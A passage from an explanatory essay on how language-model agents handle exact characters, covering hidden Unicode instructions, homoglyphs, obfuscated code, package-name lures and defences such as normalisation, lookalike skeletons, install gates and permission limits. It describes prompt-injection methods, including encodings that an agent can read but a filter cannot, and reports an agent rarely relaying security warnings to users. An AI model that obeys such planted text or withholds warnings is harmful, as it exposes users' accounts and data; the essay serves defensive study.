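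Chong suspects that tokenisation is partly responsible. A vertical stroke runs through several lines of text, and the tokeniser may merge it with different neighbours on each line. Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because the models did almost as badly with images, which don't pass through the text tokeniser.

The near-zero scores may also make the puzzles look safer than they are, because one wrong character counts as a failure. Gemini's answers to the images had an average similarity of 55% to the correct text. If we treat this roughly as the chance of getting each character right, the model would get an 11-character string fully correct about once in 700 attempts. At 90% per character, it would solve 31% of the puzzles. A website that sees almost no successful bots could therefore see many once the next version of a model is released.

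Chong also tested the models at their default settings, asked only for the answer, did not mention a code tool and had no human comparison group. Chong expects that developers could train models to solve the puzzles. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting that training on layouts drawn in characters improved models' spatial reasoning, including on tasks in other formats.

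Picture puzzles have a similar history. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed older logic puzzles 80% to 100% of the time. *COGNITION* (2025) found that models still had trouble with exact positions and accurate counts. Liu and colleagues designed new puzzles that most agents fail, but they describe the field as an arms race in which defenders have to keep replacing their tests. They also argue that even a 50% machine pass rate is a critical failure, because a single success lets the agent in.

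### Exercises with lookalike characters

Teachers have a related problem, since students can paste homework questions into a chatbot. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by using homoglyphs to write questions that look normal to a student but that a model misreads.

Swapping in lookalike characters did not work well. ChatGPT and Gemini answered a well-known question correctly after the researchers replaced nearly all its characters, which made it hard even for people to read. The question was probably in the models' training data, so they could fill in whatever was missing. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from a standard exercise, the models put it back.

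The researchers therefore changed the questions. One exercise asks students to show that the product of a nonzero rational number x and an irrational number y is irrational. The researchers changed x to 7x, then replaced the 7 with a lookalike character. They chose this character by asking models about candidates until they found one that the models didn't recognise. ChatGPT ignored the lookalike and proved the original statement. In another exercise, the researchers replaced the 8 in "8-gallon jug" with a character that looks like a 6, and Gemini solved the familiar problem with eight gallons.

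On 69 questions, Alexander and colleagues needed an average of 1.5 attempts to fool ChatGPT and 1.7 to fool Gemini. The method works partly because the models have memorised textbooks so well. It is also less damaging than it sounds. In one case, ChatGPT's proof about x would answer the altered question if it added that 7x is also rational. In another, ChatGPT's reply included a note that some symbols seemed to have displayed wrongly, which would alert any student who read it.

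The study assumes that students copy and paste without thinking. Retyping one digit defeats the method, and a screenshot might too. The method also depends on the models' current blind spots. The researchers left Claude out of the main experiment because it requires an account that stores the prompts, which they feared could make the method less effective. The method is a weak safeguard because it may stop working once model developers have seen it, though it may still discourage some students.

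Alexander and colleagues searched for characters that people can read and models can't. An attacker could test candidates in the same way to find a disguised form of an instruction that the model can read and a filter can't.

### Hard to read, or secret?

Programmers sometimes obfuscate code, rewriting it so that it runs as before but is hard to understand. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this stops models. They obfuscated short programs in five ways, such as giving variables meaningless names or adding code that never runs, and had seven models translate the programs into Python. A translation counted as correct if it passed the program's tests.

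The strongest models lost little or no accuracy when the programs were disguised. GPT-4.1 translated 92.9% of the plain programs correctly and 90.0% of the disguised ones, while Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. The older Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. Six of the seven models did worse when they first rewrote the disguised program to clean it up than when they translated it directly.

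These were short programs from a widely used public benchmark, so the models may have recognised some of them. The input could also include the original problem description, and a model might write the program from that without understanding the disguised code. Even so, the results do not support the idea that making text look confusing prevents a capable model from reading it.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026) tested whether five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 could find an internet address hidden in each of 336 JavaScript programs. Each program had 13 versions, of which one was plain, four had ordinary disguises and eight used encryption. Four of the models found the address in all the plain and disguised versions, but almost never in the encrypted ones. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, reported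 an address in 38.5% of all the files, which matches the share that was not encrypted (5 out of 13).

Encryption did not reliably keep the address unreadable, because the key and the decryption routine were in the same file. In the simpler versions, the program used XOR, which combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key and restores the message when applied again with the same key. With the key byte 27, the digit 1, whose code is 49, becomes 42, and applying XOR again turns 42 back into 49. Anyone could decrypt a short address this way with pencil and paper.

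The prompt told the models to reply only with a verdict and the address in a fixed format, so they had no room to write out their working, and the study describes no code tool. Morales and colleagues conclude that such models lack the ability to reason about what code does, but the experiment shows only that they couldn't do it immediately and unaided.

A code tool would probably change the result completely. The model would no longer have to decrypt anything. It would only have to find the decryption routine and run it, and the researchers confirmed that the routine returns the right address when they checked their own files. (Running a stranger's code has dangers of its own, so an agent should do this only in an isolated environment.)

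A strong cipher such as AES-256, with a secret and randomly chosen key, keeps a message from weak and strong models alike, even those with a code tool, because they lack the key and more skill can't supply it. An obfuscated program, or an encrypted one that contains its own key, includes all the information needed to read it. A model that can't read it lacks only the skill or the means, which the next model or tool may provide.

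The agent's inability to decode some messages does not protect its owner, however, because a prompt injection works only if the agent understands it. Unlike someone who encrypts a message to keep others from reading it, an attacker has reason to look for an encoding that the agent can read.

### A fixed and tested system

The limit can still lower risk. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort incoming email into five folders. The model has no code tool, and the shop runs a stored copy that never changes. If Graves's results without hints or tools are a guide, invisible instructions would seldom work. An attack that would have worked once a week with plain text might work once in several months, and the shop can measure that reduction.

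This safeguard lasts only as long as the system stays the same. It needs new tests after a change of model or tools, and even after a change to the system prompt, since hints in the system prompt made a large difference in *Reverse CAPTCHA*. A shop that uses a model through an online service may not control when the provider changes it. It is safer to design the system as if the model could read everything, and to treat any failure to read as extra protection.

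Some uses can also tolerate much more failure than an agent with access to a bank account can. A teacher may be satisfied if lookalike characters persuade half the class to do the exercises themselves, and a website owner may be satisfied if a puzzle makes mass visits by bots too expensive.

### When the filter cannot read

Many developers use a second model to filter text before the agent receives it. Although a disguised instruction does nothing if the agent can't read it, the same limit in the filter lets the instruction through.

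The dangerous texts are those that the agent can decode and the filter can't. This gap arises easily because a filter has to inspect everything, so developers often choose a small, cheap model for it. In tests by Morales and colleagues, Command-R7B, the smallest model, found none of the addresses in programs whose structure had been heavily rearranged, while the other four models found all of them. As a filter for any of those four, it would have missed addresses that the agent could read. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's totals for Command-R7B don't quite match its results for each disguise.

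Two copies of the same model can also differ in what they can read. If the agent has a code tool and the filter doesn't, the agent may decode a message that the filter passed as harmless.

A filter that can't read something should at least flag the failure, but the models in the study rarely did. They could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". GPT-4 Turbo failed to report an address in about 2,680 files, answering "don't know" for only 37 of them and "no" for nearly all the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro never answered "don't know", and about one in eight of the addresses it reported was wrong.

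Command-R7B's answers were more cautious, with "don't know" for 35% of the rearranged programs and "no" for the other 65%. An operator who blocked every "don't know" would have stopped about a third of those files and let the rest through as clean.

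## What should handle exact characters instead of the model?

An ordinary program can easily tell azurecore from azure-core because it compares the two strings one code point at a time. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard for detecting deceptive text, assumes this and focuses on protecting people, who may not notice that two names differ. A language model can also miss a difference that any ordinary program would find. Developers can avoid this problem by using ordinary code for exact comparisons and the model for work that requires understanding, such as recognising that an email is an invoice for a boiler repair.

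Comparing characters won't stop a plainly written request to forward bank statements. To guard against such requests, the developer has to limit what the agent can do, so that even a completely deceived model causes little harm.

### Why not just tell the model to check?

Bagmar and Saraf gave three OpenAI models increasingly specific advice about package sources, to see if it would help them catch two problems they had missed. One was a hidden line in a project's list of packages that added an untrusted package server. The other was a package version with a known security hole. As the advice became more specific, the share of runs in which the models caught the hidden server rose from 0% to 33%, 87% and finally 93%, but they never caught the unsafe version. With a separate instruction to check versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from catching the unsafe version in 2 of 10 runs to catching it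 in all 10.

So the models could do these checks but mostly did only the ones the prompt mentioned. To rely on the model, a developer would have to think of every check in advance, and could often write those checks as a program instead.

Warnings have a similar weakness. The JavaScript package manager npm reports known security problems only after it has installed a package. In 20 such installations, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the warning on to the user every time, while GPT-5.5 did so only once. The package may also have run its code before the user sees the warning. A check should therefore run before the action and be able to block it, whatever the model decides.

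### Preparing text for the model

An email or web page reaches the agent's software as bytes. Before the model receives it, the software should

1. decode the bytes into characters and report any that are invalid
2. normalise the text, so that different encodings of the same character become identical
3. remove suspicious invisible characters or make them visible
4. run any filters on the result, and give that same text to both the agent and anyone who reviews its work.

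(If the service accepts token numbers as input, it should also decode and re-tokenise them.)

The order of filtering and removing invalid bytes matters. Suppose a filter searches for "bank statements" and finds nothing because an invalid byte interrupts the second word. If another program then deletes that byte, the agent receives the phrase the filter was looking for. In *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, Sivonen (2018) argued that silently dropping invalid data is more dangerous than reporting an error or inserting a visible marker.

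The last step also means that a reviewer shouldn't approve a web page based on how it looks in a browser if the agent receives the page's source, including comments and hidden paragraphs. The software can either remove the hidden parts before the agent and the reviewer see the page, or show them to the reviewer.

### What normalisation changes

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines several kinds of normalisation. NFC merges different encodings of the same character, while NFKC also merges many variants that differ in appearance.

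| Original | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| C followed by a separate cedilla | Ç | Ç |
| ohm sign | Greek Ω | Greek Ω |
| ﬁ as a single character | unchanged | f and i |
| 10⁹ | unchanged | 109 |
| Cyrillic а | unchanged | unchanged |
| zero-width joiner | unchanged | unchanged |

The fourth row shows why the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text: it would turn 10⁹ (a billion) into 109. It is safer to give the agent and the reviewer text in NFC, and let the filter also search a temporary copy in NFKC. Joining two normalised pieces can produce unnormalised text, so the software should normalise the whole input after assembling it.

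Neither form affects the Cyrillic а, because Unicode assigns code points to characters, not shapes. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* gives the example of the Latin capital B and the Greek capital beta, which look the same in most fonts. Their lowercase forms are b and β, so if both capitals had the same code point, a program couldn't determine which lowercase letter to use.

Normalisation doesn't correct spelling either. "Bnak statemnets" consists entirely of ordinary English letters, which all the forms leave alone.

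### Detecting lookalikes

Lookalikes require a separate test. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* describes how to reduce a string to a "skeleton". In the simplest case, a program splits accented characters into letters and accents, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its shape, and normalises the result again. Two strings X and Y count as confusable if

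skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

For example, "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its a's are Latin or Cyrillic. The string "paypa1" also has that skeleton, because the letter l represents the digit 1.

The table of representatives covers about 6,565 characters and is meant for detecting lookalikes, not for rewriting text, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A developer who replaced an email with its skeleton would turn every 1 in the account number into an l.

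Checking whether a name could be confused with any other string produces many false alarms, because many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike. An agent usually only needs to check whether the name has the same skeleton as an approved name but different code points. A simpler rule, rejecting names that mix alphabets, would catch the altered "paypal" but miss "ѕсоре", which looks like the English word "scope" but is entirely Cyrillic.

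Even a perfect lookalike test would stop only a small part of phishing. The Unicode Consortium says the danger of lookalikes is often overstated, because most phishing uses other deception or misleading names such as "secure-wellsfargo.com". That address contains no unusual characters, and its skeleton differs from that of the bank's real address, so a lookalike test would miss it. A program can block it by comparing the registered part of the address with a list of approved sites.

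### Invisible characters that people need

Deleting every zero-width character to stop invisible instructions would damage text in languages that need them. In Persian, inserting a zero-width non-joiner changes one word from "names of" to "a letter". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without the same character, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display properly. Graves adds that joiners link the parts of some emoji.

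He recommends removing tag characters and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters, but keeping ordinary joiners. This is a sensible starting point, although removing every tag character would turn the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags.

The number of zero-width characters and their context help to distinguish hidden instructions from legitimate spelling. In one of Graves's encodings, a twelve-character instruction took 96 zero-width characters in a row, whereas a Persian word may need one between two letters. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* gives detailed rules for where a joiner is legitimate in an identifier. The rules aren't perfect, since most of the sequences they allow in Tamil look the same with and without the joiner.

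Identifiers can have stricter rules than ordinary text. The RFC Editor's *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, an internet standards document, advises developers to specify which characters a text field accepts instead of accepting all of Unicode. A field for Python package names can be stricter than one for people's names because it needs only English letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and full stops. A program can therefore reject a Cyrillic letter or an invisible character immediately.

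When software removes something, it should leave a visible marker and a record. In a comment on the standard for web addresses, Sivonen quotes Unicode's advice to replace forbidden characters in a domain name with a marker the user can see.

### Handling identifiers without copying them

The most reliable check on an identifier is exact comparison with an approved list, such as the packages a company allows or the accounts a customer has paid before. The program making the comparison should follow the same rules as the system that uses the identifier. For example, a program checking Python packages must treat azure-core and azure_core as the same name but azurecore as a different one, because Python's package index does.

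Some developers check only whether a package exists, which isn't enough if an attacker has registered the name the model got wrong. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested software that inspects programs written by two Llama models. It flagged 179 package names as probably invented, but 90 of them were already in Python's package index. The software flagged those 90 because of signs such as missing maintainers, and nobody confirmed that they were malicious.

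Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would have missed half of the invented names. Their data probably exaggerate this, because the software also collected names from import statements, where a package's name can differ from its install name. A correct program that uses the image package Pillow contains the line `import PIL`, and "pil" accounts for 36 of the 90 flags. Five similar cases, such as "skimage" for scikit-image, account for another 18. Many of these flags may therefore be false alarms. A check on installations should look at the name in the install command, which determines what the computer downloads.

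Once a program has the right identifier, the model doesn't need to write it out. The software can store a plumber's account number and give the model a short reference, such as "plumber". When the model outputs a payment to "plumber", the software fills in the stored number, which avoids the copying errors that make long strings unreliable. The model can still select the wrong reference, so distinct words are safer than "payee-1" and "payee-2", where one wrong character selects another valid account. The software or the user should choose the references, because a sender who could choose them might call their own account "plumber".

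When a person or model has to copy a number, a checksum can detect most mistakes. International bank account numbers (IBANs), for example, include two check digits. To verify an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a two-digit number, and checks that dividing the result by 97 leaves a remainder of 1.

If one digit is wrong, the large number changes by

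d × 10ᵏ

where d is between 1 and 9 and k depends on the digit's position. Since 97 is prime and divides neither d nor a power of ten, the remainder always changes. For example, writing 8 instead of 3 in the thousands place adds 5,000, which changes the remainder by 53. Swapping two different neighbouring digits changes the number by 9 × d × 10ᵏ, so the check always detects that too. A random number passes about once in 97 times. But the attacker's own account number also has valid check digits, so a checksum can show that the agent copied a number correctly and still says nothing about who owns the account.

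An unfamiliar identifier may still need a person's approval. A program should display the approved name next to the new one and mark the difference, for example "hyphen missing after azure" or "the second letter is a Cyrillic а, not a Latin a". If the person sees only "Install azurecore?", they have to find the mistake themselves. The model shouldn't write this comparison, because it may have missed the difference too.

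### A package name with one character missing

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to connect a project to Microsoft's cloud service, and the agent finds a tutorial that recommends installing azurecore. The correct name is azure-core, with a hyphen. Agents in Bagmar and Saraf's study installed azurecore, among other wrong names.

1. The software decodes and normalises the web page and checks it for invisible characters. It finds nothing, since azurecore contains only ordinary letters.
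2. The model doesn't notice the missing hyphen and requests the command `pip install azurecore`.
3. A separate program, the gate, intercepts the command before it runs. It finds no azurecore on the approved list and blocks the installation.
4. The gate looks for similar approved names by calculating the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The distance from azurecore to azure-core is 1, so the gate shows the programmer both names and marks the hyphen.
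5. The programmer chooses azure-core. The gate takes the name, version and download source from its list. After the download, it compares the file's hash with the stored one before any code from the package runs.

The third step stops the wrong package whether or not the model noticed anything. The table shows what each safeguard catches.

| Problem | Safeguard that catches it | What still gets through |
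|---|---|---|
| Invisible instruction on the page | Check for invisible characters | Hidden text that the check doesn't recognise |
| Misspelled, lookalike or invented package name | Approved list | A wrong name that someone approved |
| Right name, untrusted server | Check of the download source | A malicious package on a trusted server |
| Altered file | Hash | A file that was malicious when someone approved it |
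| Version with a known security hole | Vulnerability database | A hole that nobody has reported |
| Plainly written order to send the project's passwords to a stranger | None of the character checks | Anything the agent has permission to do |

Bagmar and Saraf built a similar gate for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. It compared package names with known ones, checked whether a package existed and how old it was, inspected the download source and configuration, and searched a vulnerability database, but it had no approved list. It caught the attack in 10 of 11 scenarios, including the vulnerable versions that all nine combinations of model and harness had installed in every run.

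When an error message included an instruction to install a real but unrelated package, the gate did not block the package, but the models refused to install it every time. An approved list would have blocked this package too, but someone would then have to approve each new package before the agent could use it.

The researchers tested the gate only on attacks they had designed it to catch, so the result of 10 out of 11 doesn't show how it would handle new ones. The gate also recognises only certain install commands, and a project can install packages in other ways. A more complete gate would inspect the final list of packages just before installation, whatever command requested them.

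### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The last row of the table requires limits on permissions. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the agent had all the developer's permissions, including access to passwords for online services, and so did any package it installed. If the agent works in an isolated environment that contains no passwords, neither a malicious package nor a persuasive web page can make it reveal them.

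When the woman pays her plumber, the bank's software could let the agent pay only saved accounts, up to a fixed amount, and require her to confirm any new account. Her email software could stop an agent that reads strangers' messages from sending attachments to new addresses. The request for her bank statements would then fail even if the model tried to comply.

These limits also make the agent less useful, and they don't prevent all harm. A deceptive email could still cause the agent to pay the real plumber twice. Developers therefore have to set the limits for each task, based on how much damage they could accept if the model followed a stranger's instructions.

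### Testing the whole system

Tests should include the software around the model, because it can change the result. When Bagmar and Saraf gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same project with an untrusted local package server, it avoided the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. A developer should also repeat the tests with each tool on and off and after every change of model. Testing with each safeguard off shows whether it prevents attacks or whether the model would have ignored them anyway.

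The attacks can be harmless. Graves asked for a wrong trivia answer, and a test package can just record that it ran. Testers should check what the agent did instead of relying on its report. Bagmar and Saraf, for example, checked which packages were on the computer at the end of each run.

The tests should also include harmless input, because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. This input should include Persian and Hindi messages, emoji, accented names and folder names in several languages. In a first estimate of false alarms, Bagmar and Saraf's name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages, such as tomli, whose name is one letter longer than toml. At that rate, a project with 200 packages would have about one false alarm, and the developer could permanently approve that package. False alarms about email would be harder to eliminate, because each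 message is new.

A test with no failures still leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a perfect result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
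| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 30 or more trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

The trials must be independent, and repeating one attack 300 times doesn't make them so. Bagmar and Saraf ran eight of their attacks ten times on each of nine configurations. In 56 of the 72 combinations, all ten runs had the same outcome, so the later runs added little information. Repeated runs measure how consistently an agent handles one email. To estimate how often it will fail on the emails it receives, a tester needs 300 different messages that resemble them.
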